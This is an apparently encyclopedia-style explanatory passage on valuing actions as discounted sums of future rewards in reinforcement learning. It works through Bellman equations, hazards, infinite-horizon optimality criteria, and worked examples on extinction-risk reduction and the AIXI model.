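# The value of an action as a discounted sum of future rewards, and how small probabilities can decide it

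## What does it mean to value an action by its discounted future reward?

The discounted sum of future rewards is the standard measure of how good an action is in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Economics, operations research and game theory use closely related sums. The sum is calculated by adding up the rewards expected after the action, with less weight on later ones. If the process might stop before a reward arrives, that reward gets still less weight. When the reward and the chance of continuing are both constant, the sum is a geometric series, and its total can be many times larger than any single reward. A small reward for each step the process continues can therefore count for more than a large one-time reward.

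### An agent that can run or stop

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choice under uncertainty. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces the problem to signals passed between an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. The agent observes a state, the facts about the present that affect what happens next, and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

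One example is a machine with two states, running and stopped. While it is running, it has two actions, run and stop. Each step it runs, it receives a step reward r, which may be positive or negative. It then either survives to the next step, with probability p, or breaks down, with probability 1 − p (the hazard), which ends the run. The stop action ends the run at once.

Stopped is a terminal state, one that ends the run. By convention, the chapter treats the end of a run as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward. This convention starts to matter once a designer shifts every reward up or down. A designer can also add an exit reward, which is a one-time reward or penalty for ending the run. For this machine, the exit reward is zero.

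A policy is a rule that fixes the probability of each action in each state. "Always run" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every step and stop on tails". The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run. Write γ for the discount factor, the weight, between 0 and 1, of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

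Suppose the machine earns 1 per step and breaks down after its third step. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With γ = 0, only the first reward would count.

Using a single number rests on what the chapter calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. The chapter allows that the framework may not represent every decision problem usefully. The hypothesis matters little for a machine with one kind of reward.

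### The action value and the Bellman equation

The return can differ from run to run, partly because of chance. The action value, Q(s, a), averages over the possible runs. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from following that policy from state s onwards.

Nobody has to list every possible future to find these numbers. The return from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and taking the average of both sides gives the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of an action is the reward expected for this step, plus the discount factor times the average value of the states that may come next. In symbols, with P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′,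 and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks a in s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summing over the next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

The machine has only two possible next states, so its equations are short:

Q(running, run) = r + γ · p · V(running) + γ · (1 − p) · 0

Q(running, stop) = 0

Under the policy "always run", the value of the running state is the same as the value of choosing run. Call both V. Then V = r + γpV, and solving for V gives

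V = r / (1 − γp).

The definition includes the policy, which can change the value a great deal. If the policy chooses run with probability q at every later step, and otherwise stops, the same algebra gives Q(running, run) = r / (1 − γpq). With r = 1 and γp = 0.9, running now is worth 10 if the machine will always run later, and about 1.8 if it will run with probability 0.5 at each step. The state and action are the same in both cases, but the chance of stopping later lowers the value just as a higher risk of breakdown would.

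To find the best policy rather than evaluate a fixed one, we replace the second equation with V(s) = max Q(s, a). The value of a state is then the highest action value available there, assuming later choices follow the same rule. Bellman justified this with what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to.

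### The geometric series

Adding up the terms one at a time leads to the same answer and shows where its size comes from. The machine receives the first r for certain. It receives the second only if it survives one step, which has probability p, and that reward carries the weight γ, so it adds γp · r to the expected total. The third requires surviving twice and adds (γp)² · r. Write β for the combined factor γp. Under "always run",

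V = r + rβ + rβ² + rβ³ + …

Cut the sum off after n terms and call the result Sₙ. Multiplying Sₙ by β moves every term one place along, so subtracting βSₙ from Sₙ cancels everything except the first term of one and the last term of the other:

Sₙ − βSₙ = r − rβⁿ, and so Sₙ = r(1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β).

When β is less than 1, βⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the sum converges to V = r / (1 − β). When β = 1, the terms never shrink, so the sum has no finite value unless r is zero.

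For r = 1 the results are:

| Combined factor β | Value, 1/(1 − β) | Share of the value from the first 10 steps | Steps needed to collect half the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10% | 69 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the value by five, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. The smaller increase has the larger effect because the value is inversely proportional to the gap between β and 1, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 divides that gap by ten. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − β), is the number of undiscounted steps that would give the same total as the infinite discounted sum. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At β = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, but about 35% of the value comes from later steps.

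The series also works when the reward is constant only from some point on. In one of the chapter's exercises, the first reward is 2 and every later reward is 7, forever, with γ = 0.9 and no risk of ending. The sevens are worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 at the step where they begin. Discounted back one step, they are worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so the whole sequence is worth 2 + 63 = 65, nearly all of it from rewards after the first.

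Repeated substitution solves the Bellman equation V = r + βV from any starting guess. Each guess for V goes into the right-hand side, and the result becomes the next guess. With r = 1 and β = 0.9, a first guess of 0 leads to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, which are the partial sums of the series. The distance from the true value of 10 shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29. A β close to 1 makes the value large and the calculation slow.

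### How a discount and a risk of ending differ

In the formula r/(1 − γp), the discount factor γ and the survival probability p appear only as a product. With r = 1, a machine with γ = 0.9 that never breaks down has a value of 10, and so does a machine with no discounting and a one-in-ten chance of breaking down after each step. Game theorists routinely use this equivalence, and often read the discount factor of a repeated game as the probability that the players will meet for another round.

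The two machines match only in their average return. The discounted machine never fails, so its return is always exactly 10. The undiscounted machine's return equals the number of steps it lasts, which is 1 in a tenth of runs, at most 7 in about half, and occasionally 40 or 50. An agent that maximises expected return treats the two alike, but anyone who cares about the spread of outcomes would not. The match also depends on rewards being zero after a breakdown. If ending the run carried an exit reward, the hazard would add a term to the Bellman equation that a pure discount does not have.

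The hazard must also be constant. Thuijsman (1992) states in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* that if a game may stop after any round and all the stopping probabilities are equal, studying its total income is equivalent to studying discounted income in a related game that never stops. When the hazard varies between states or actions, a single discount factor generally cannot represent it.

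An agent's actions often affect how long it lasts. They can raise or lower the hazard, which is a fact about the environment, but they can't change the discount factor, which expresses a preference or a designer's choice of objective. For example, the machine could have a third action, repair, which takes one step, earns nothing and permanently cuts the hazard from 10% to 1%, starting with the step after the repair. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, β without the repair is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the value of running on is about 9.2. If the machine repairs, it gives up one reward and must first survive the repair step at the old hazard, but the running state that follows is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.3. Repairing now is therefore worth 0.891 × 50.3, or about 45.

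Now suppose the whole factor of 0.891 is discount and the machine never breaks down. Running on is still worth 9.2. Repair can't lower the risk of a breakdown and only delays the rewards by a step, so its value is 0.891 × 9.2, about 8.2. Running on has the same value for both machines, but stopping for repairs is the better choice only for the first.

The textbook chapter gives an example in which the risk depends on what the agent does. A battery-powered robot collects empty cans. If it searches when its battery is low, the battery may run flat, which gives a reward of −3. Waiting for someone to bring a can avoids that risk but collects fewer cans on average. A flat battery does not end the run, because the robot is rescued and goes on working. The environment sets the probability of a flat battery for each action, and the robot chooses which action to take.

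### Where the formula came from

Economists usually trace discounted utility to Paul Samuelson's 1937 paper "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted a unique measure of utility and that choice over time was a by-product of his method for obtaining one. In this tradition, the weight on later utility describes how a person values the future, not how likely they are to be alive to see it.

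The idea of a risk of ending came from a separate line of work. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who move through a series of positions, where one player's gain at each step is the other's loss. In his opening sentence, which Neyman and Sorin (2003) reprint in *Stochastic Games and Applications*, the two players jointly control the probabilities of moving from one position to the next. Shapley required that play have a positive chance of stopping at every position, whatever the players choose. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* explains that play then ends with probability 1 and the expected payoff is finite.

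*Shapley's Stochastic Games*, lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), derives the size of the bound. Let M be the largest amount that can change hands in one step and s the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game. The expected total cannot exceed M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which equals M/s. This is the machine's series with 1 − s in place of β, and Shapley obtained it without a discount factor. The proof that the game has a definite value also uses the repeated substitution described above, and each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − s.

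According to Thuijsman, Shapley's model combined John von Neumann's matrix games with Bellman's dynamic programming. In dynamic programming, one person chooses an action at each stage, and that action determines both an immediate payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Bellman's 1957 book *Dynamic Programming* explained the method at length, including the principle of optimality. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out that a stochastic game that never ends is a Markov decision process if one of the players is a dummy.

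In a 1965 paper on consumers with uncertain lifetimes, Menahem Yaari modeled a consumer who weights later consumption by both impatience and the chance of still being alive. A risk of death therefore acts like additional discounting. Fair annuities pay survivors a higher return because the dead forfeit theirs, which can cancel the effect of that risk on how consumption changes over time without changing the consumer's impatience.

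### Reasons to discount

One reason to discount is impatience, meaning that the agent or its designer prefers to get rewards sooner. In one of the chapter's exercises, a robot receives +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times, with no discounting. Every successful escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and one on the hundredth about 0.00003. Discounting also shrinks later penalties, so a controller that receives −1 when the pole it is balancing falls over, and zero otherwise, does best by delaying the fall.

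The risk that rewards will end justifies giving later rewards a lower weight, even for an agent with no impatience, and a designer can determine that weight by counting how often machines break down. A designer who has already included this risk in the transition probabilities should not lower γ for it as well. If the true survival probability is 0.9 and the designer also sets γ to 0.9 because of the same breakdowns, β falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the machine's value drops from 10 to about 5.3.

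The chapter introduces discounting for a mathematical reason. In a task with no natural end, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, but any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. The need for a finite sum is therefore no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.99, although for a machine that never breaks down, the value of running is 10 with a γ of 0.9 and 100 with a γ of 0.99.

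## When is the infinite sum finite, and what can be done when it is not?

If the rewards are bounded, a combined factor β below 1 keeps the value finite. Rewards that grow without limit need a stricter condition. Without a discount, the expected total can also be infinite if the risk of a breakdown at each step falls over time, even if it never reaches zero.

### Bounded and growing rewards

Suppose every reward lies between −M and M for some number M. The reward t steps ahead can then add or subtract at most Mβᵗ from the expected total. When β is below 1, these limits form a geometric series that sums to M/(1 − β). The terms from step n onwards can change the total by at most Mβⁿ/(1 − β), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the partial sums converge to a finite value. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.9, every policy has a value between −10 and 10.

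Now let the first reward be r and let each later reward be g times the one before. The reward t steps ahead is rgᵗ and has the weight βᵗ, so it adds r(gβ)ᵗ to the total. The product gβ takes the place of β, and

V = r / (1 − gβ) if gβ is below 1.

If gβ is 1 or more and r is positive, the terms never shrink and the sum is infinite.

For a machine with β = 0.9 and a first reward of 1, rewards that grow by 5% per step give gβ = 0.945 and a value of about 18.2, compared with 10 for constant rewards. If the rewards grow by 20% per step, gβ is 1.08. The first 10 terms then add up to 14.5 and the first 100 to about 27,500, and the sum keeps growing without limit. At a constant growth rate, the sum is finite only if that rate is below 1/0.9 − 1, or about 11%. The sum is also finite when the ratio between successive rewards falls towards 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on have a total value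 of 1/(1 − β)² = 100 at β = 0.9.

If the factor of 0.9 is entirely a survival probability, the machine with 20% growth lasts 10 steps on average and is certain to break down eventually. Each run that ends pays a finite amount, but the expected payment is infinite. The St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected prize, has the same structure.

### Average and typical lifetimes

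Long runs contribute much of the expected return even when the rewards don't grow. With r = 1 and no discounting, the expected return is the mean lifetime, 1/(1 − p). The median lifetime is only about 0.69/(1 − p) when p is close to 1. For p = 0.99, the mean is 100 steps and the median is 69.

A machine runs for more than m steps with probability pᵐ. Machines that do so run for m + 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so they contribute pᵐ(m + 1/(1 − p)) to the mean. At p = 0.99, the longer half of the runs contributes 84% of the mean, and the 5% of runs that last more than 300 steps contribute about 20%. Someone who watched only a few machines would probably underestimate the mean, because runs this long are rare.

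### Hazards that fall over time

A machine might become more reliable as it ages. Let hₖ be the hazard after step k, which is the chance that the machine stops then if it is still running. Its chance of reaching step n is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ₋₁), and its chance of running forever is the limit of this product as n grows. If every hazard is below 1, the limit is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972) likewise computes the chance of ever stopping as one minus the product of all the probabilities of continuing.

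The expected number of steps is the sum of the chances of reaching each step. Four patterns of hazard give very different results:

| Hazard after step k | Chance of reaching step n | Chance of running forever | Mean lifetime in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ | 0 | 10 |
| 2/(k + 2) | 2/(n(n + 1)) | 0 | 2 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 1/n | 0 | infinite |
| 1/(k + 1)² | (n + 1)/(2n) | 1/2 | infinite |

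In the second row, the hazard falls to zero, but too slowly to help much. In the third row, every machine eventually breaks down, half of them after a single step, yet the mean lifetime is infinite. In the last row, the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Every step carries some risk, but half the machines never break down, so any constant positive reward has an infinite undiscounted total.

A discount keeps all these values finite. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the machine in the third row is worth about 2.6 and the one in the last row about 6.3. The hazard an agent expects can also fall when the true hazard is constant but unknown to it, because survival is evidence that the hazard is low.

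### Ranking infinite totals

Without a discount, an agent may have to choose between two infinite sums. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) gives a simple case, a choice between two units of value at every time and one unit at every time. Both totals are the same infinity, even though the first option looks better. Adding a million units to the start of either doesn't change its total. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the partial sums alternate between 1 and 0, so there is no total.

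Each of the usual ways to handle an infinite sum compares something other than the totals. Three machines that never break down can serve as an example. Machine A pays 2 per step. Machine B pays 1 per step, plus an extra 50 on the first step. Machine C pays 1 per step.

One option is to compare the average reward per step over ever longer periods. The averages are 2 for A and 1 for both B and C, so A ranks first. The extra 50 has no effect because any finite amount spread over infinitely many steps averages to zero. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes this insensitivity to finite differences as the standard criticism of the criterion. The criterion is also useless for a machine with a constant hazard, because its run eventually ends and its average is zero whatever it earned before that.

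Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average can also jump when a policy barely changes. A machine that never breaks down has an average reward of r if it always runs. If its policy instead has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it permanently at each step, the average is zero.

A second calculation can break ties between averages. The bias of a policy is the expected sum of the differences between its rewards and its long-run average, and on this measure B beats C by 50. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses bias as a further test for policies that share the best average. An agent that has to learn the rewards can't always tell whether two averages are tied. In an example from *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025), one policy has a long-run average of 2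 and the other 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better because of an early reward, but any positive θ makes the second better. No amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero. The chance that their learning algorithm recommends the wrong policy still shrinks toward zero as it collects more data, but in a case like this it can never certify that its recommendation is right.

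Under the overtaking criterion, one stream of rewards is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its running total is never smaller. A's total passes B's after 50 steps and stays ahead, and B stays ahead of C from the start. This criterion counts early rewards, but it can fail to rank two streams. In Jonsson's example, one action leads to rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other to c, 2, 0, 2, …. With c = 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the lead switches at every step and neither overtakes the other. The same happens for every c between 0 and 2. Averaging the gap between the running totals ranks the two actions, and the first is at least as good when c is 1 or less.

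Overtaking also allows the eventual winner to lag behind for any length of time. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) considers an agent that wants to reach a target, and compares choices by the agent's chance of having arrived by a given step. The choice that overtakes can differ from the one with the shortest expected journey. Suppose one route has a 25% chance of success at every step, and another has a 50% chance on the first step and 20% on each later one. The first takes 4 steps on average and the second takes 3.5. But from the eighth step onwards, an agent on the first route is more likely to have arrived.

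Changing the order of the rewards can also change an overtaking comparison. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first stream rearranges infinitely many entries of the second, but its running total becomes larger and stays larger. This is a bigger problem when the entries represent generations of people who deserve equal treatment than when they represent one machine's rewards over time. Jonsson notes that nobody can write down an explicit rule that compares all streams of 0s and 1s, always ranks a stream higher if a reward at any time is increased, and treats two streams as equal when they differ only by a swap of two entries.

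### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best, or tied for best, at every discount factor close enough to 1. Machine A is worth 2/(1 − γ) and machine B is worth 50 + 1/(1 − γ), so A is better at every γ above 0.98. B is better than C at every γ, so Blackwell's criterion still counts B's extra 50.

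A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. A finite problem has only finitely many stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The Bellman equations imply that each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Beyond some γ below 1, therefore, no two policies change rank, and the best policy there stays best as γ approaches 1.

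Among policies that give the robot in the maze the highest chance of success, Blackwell optimality also favours the quickest. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this criterion to define the aim of keeping responses short while keeping accuracy as high as possible. With a smaller γ, a policy could achieve a higher value by giving up some accuracy to finish sooner.

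It is hard to know how close to 1 γ must be to guarantee Blackwell optimality. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which one action is worth 1 at every discount factor and another is worth 6γ − 8γ². The second is better when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is better outside that range. They also show that a longer chain of rewards can make the best action switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Their general formula gives a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough. For a problem with only two states, where probabilities and rewards are multiples of 0.1 and rewards are at most 1, that γ is within about 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1. The formula covers the worst case, and most problems should not need a γ nearly so close to 1, but using a γ of 0.99 or 0.999 does not prove Blackwell optimality.

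### Problems with no best policy

The existence proof fails when there are infinitely many states. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives an example he credits to Ralph Strauch. At step i, with no discounting, an agent can either take a prize of 1 − 1/i and finish, or get nothing and go on to step i + 1. Waiting one more step always leads to a larger prize, so no stopping time is best, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, for example 0.99 by stopping at step 100, but it can't get 1.

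With γ = 0.9, the problem has a best policy. An agent at step 2 should wait until step 4 and take 0.75, which is worth about 0.61 at step 2. The discount helps only because the prizes are bounded. Hordijk and Tijms multiply the prize at step i by 1/γⁱ, which exactly cancels the discount. Every policy then has a finite value, but again none is best. If rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, a discounted problem always has a best policy.

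A risk that the process will end leads to the same result if the prizes grow fast enough. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) recounts an example of Blackwell's in which an agent at stage n can collect 2ⁿ − 1 or try for the next stage, which it reaches with probability 1/2; if it fails, it gets nothing. Waiting k stages before collecting has an expected value of (2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ, or 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ. This value rises slightly with each extra stage and approaches 2ⁿ without reaching it.

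### All-positive and all-negative problems

Undiscounted problems are easier to analyse when the rewards all have the same sign. Strauch studied the case with no positive rewards in *Negative dynamic programming* (1966), and Blackwell studied the case with no negative rewards in 1967. Their main results concern the Bellman equation for the best policy, V(s) = max Q(s, a).

For all-positive problems, Blackwell proved that a policy is optimal exactly when its own values satisfy this equation. Ross gives a short proof. If the values satisfy the equation, following another policy for one step and then switching back can't improve on the original. Repeating the argument shows the same for n steps. The rewards after switching back can't be negative, so the original policy's total is at least what any other policy collects in n steps, for every n.

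Picking the action with the highest value at each state can fail. In Strauch's prize problem, the best achievable value is 1 at every step, so waiting always appears to be the best action, and an agent that keeps waiting never collects anything.

For all-negative problems, Strauch proved that choosing the best action under the optimal values gives an optimal policy, provided every state has a best action. This works because an agent can't lose by putting off a cost forever. However, a policy's values can satisfy the Bellman equation even if the policy isn't optimal. Suppose an agent can wait for free or pay 1 to move to a state with no further costs. Never paying is optimal and costs nothing. The policy "always pay" costs 1, but its values still satisfy the Bellman equation, because waiting one step and then paying also costs 1. With any discounting, they would not, because the delayed payment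 would cost less than 1.

The two cases also differ in whether an agent can use the same rule at every step, which is called a stationary policy. Blackwell showed that if an all-positive problem with countably many states has an optimal policy, it has one that is stationary. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) extends this result to larger state spaces. In all-negative problems, Feinberg notes in *Total Reward Criteria*, stationary policies can do worse than policies that change over time.

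Peerzada describes an example of Donald Ornstein's in which an agent keeps returning to a state where it must choose a whole number n. It then has a 1/n chance of losing a dollar and finishing. If it chooses the same n every time, it is certain to lose the dollar eventually. If it chooses 101², then 102², then 103² and so on, the chances of losing on each visit have a finite sum, and the chance of ever losing the dollar is only 1 in 101.

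## How far can a tiny probability change the value of one choice?

A tiny probability of ending the run can outweigh a large reward if the machine would otherwise run for a very long time. How much it matters depends on the hazard, which is the chance of breaking down, at later steps and on how many steps the choice affects. A single 1% risk of breaking down loses, on average, 10,000 steps of reward if the hazard at each later step is one in a million, but only one step if that hazard is 1%.

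### A one-time risk

Suppose the machine can run faster for one step, which lowers its chance of surviving that step from p to p − ε. Everything afterwards stays the same. The machine receives its reward before the draw for survival, so its value changes from r + γpV to r + γ(p − ε)V. The extra risk therefore costs

εγV.

With a reward of r = 1 per step, no discount and a hazard of one in a million per step, the value V is a million, so a 1% risk of losing it lowers the expected value by 10,000. Running faster at that risk is worthwhile only if it earns a bonus of more than 10,000.

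Without a discount, V is r/h, where h is the hazard 1 − p. The cost is then (ε/h) · r, so it depends on how large the extra risk is relative to the later hazard. With a discount, V can't exceed r/(1 − γ), which limits the cost to εγr/(1 − γ) however safe the later steps are. For a 1% risk and r = 1, the costs are:

| Hazard at later steps | Cost with no discount | Cost with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
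| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

### A permanent change in the hazard

Without a discount, raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 at every step increases V from 1,000 to 10,000. With γ = 0.99, V rises only from about 91 to 99, because the steps the machine would gain are already heavily discounted.

Subtracting the two values gives a formula for the gain. If the survival probability rises from p to p′ and the value from V to V′,

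V′ − V = γ(p′ − p) · V · V′/r.

The same improvement for a single step would be worth γ(p′ − p)V, so making it permanent multiplies the gain by V′/r. In the undiscounted example, raising p by 0.0009 is worth 0.9 for one step and 9,000 permanently.

### Removing the hazard for one step

Now suppose the machine can't break down at the present step, but the usual hazard returns at the next one. Without a discount, its value is r + V instead of r + (1 − h)V. The gain is hV, and since V = r/h,

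hV = h · r/h = r.

Without a discount, removing the hazard for one step is worth exactly one step's reward, whether the machine would have lasted ten steps on average or ten million. A longer expected future makes survival more valuable, but it also means there was less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel. A discount makes the gain smaller. At h = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.09 of a step's reward.

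A choice that affects only one step can lower the hazard by at most h, so with a constant hazard it can never gain more than r. But it can raise the risk by much more than h, and so lose almost all of V. A tiny probability can therefore dominate only if the change in risk is much larger than the hazard at later steps or lasts for many steps, and only if the discount is weak enough for those later steps to count.

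Removing the hazard at one step can be worth more than one step's reward if the hazard is higher now than it will be later. If the machine faces a 1% hazard at this step and a one-in-a-million hazard at every later step, removing the present hazard is worth 10,000 steps of reward.

### Humanity's survival

The same calculation appears in a debate about the value of reducing the risk of human extinction. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each step is a century. Thorstad's later paper *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk h. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − h)/h. A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth four centuries, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999.

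Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, from h to (1 − f)h, is worth fv, where v is the value of one century. Even removing the risk completely is worth only v. The starting level of risk makes no difference, so going from 20% to 10% is worth as much as going from 2% to 1%. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

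Many people who want to reduce extinction risk argue that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important. In this model, a high risk doesn't support the claim that reducing it is important, and it counts against that claim if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2%, because high risk in later centuries shortens the future that the reduction would save.

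*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

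The main reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is h for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level. Write S for the value of the future once the risk has fallen. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − h)ᴺ] + f · h(1 − h)ᴺ⁻¹ · S.

The first term can't exceed v. The second can be very large because S depends on the low later risk. The paper calculates the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when the present risk is 20%:

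| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later risk very low. In Thorstad's example, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. But someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today.

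Thorstad accepts that this reply works mathematically but doubts that the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting every country would therefore multiply the number of people one of their governments cares about by at most twenty, which is far too little for the argument to work.

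Thorstad takes a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. The risk comes from consumption, but most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority.

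Humanity might also spread out, a possibility Rendall (2024) discusses in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of failing in a century, the chance of all ten failing in that century would be about one in ten million. The calculation doesn't apply to a danger that can spread from one settlement to another.

### Twice the reward for a one-half chance of ending

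When the hazard is large, it also matters whether the agent gets the reward before or after chance decides if the run continues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a one-half chance that the run ends before the agent gets the reward. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

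Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With the risky action, the chance of still being there also halves at every step, so always taking it is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which makes the safe action better.

If the agent received the reward before the draw, it would certainly collect the first 2. The risky action would then be worth 4/3 and the safe one still 1, so the ranking would reverse.

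Whether the reward or the draw comes first matters much less over long horizons. If the reward comes first, doubling it is worth a hazard of up to (1 − γ)/γ at every step. At γ = 0.99, that limit is about 1.01%, compared with 0.99% if the draw comes first. At γ = 0.5, the limits are 100% and 33%, respectively.

Wyeth and Hutter's example comes from a study of AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that can learn in any computable environment. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, which leaves some probability unassigned. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this probability matches a real chance of death, and they consider it just as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what happens next.

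### When the hazard is uncertain

An agent that doesn't know its hazard can calculate its value under each possible hazard and average the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the hazard is 10% and gives the remaining 0.1% to a hazard of one in a million. With r = 1 and no discount, the likely case has a value of 10 and the unlikely case a value of a million. The average is

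0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,010.

About 99% of the average value comes from the unlikely case. The agent expects to break down within a few dozen steps, yet it should refuse a bonus of 5 that carries a one-time extra 1% risk of breakdown, because that risk lowers the expected value by about 10. If the agent were certain that the hazard was 10% per step, the risk would lower it by only 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 9 in the likely case and 100 in the unlikely case, and the unlikely case contributes only about 1% of the average.

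The same arithmetic affects the argument about extinction. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second, so its expected value is about 1.7 centuries. Doubting the time of perils is therefore not enough to make the cut nearly worthless. To reach that conclusion, someone who maximises expected value must consider a large and lasting fall in risk extremely unlikely.

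The agent's credences change as the machine keeps running. In the example with a 10% hazard, the agent considers the low hazard more likely than the high one after surviving 66 steps, and after 100 steps it is about 97% sure of the low hazard. Under its initial beliefs, the probability of surviving 100 steps is only about one in a thousand.

An agent might instead consider every survival probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its chance of surviving n steps is then the average of pⁿ over that range, which is 1/(n + 1). Without a discount, the expected total for r = 1 is

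1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

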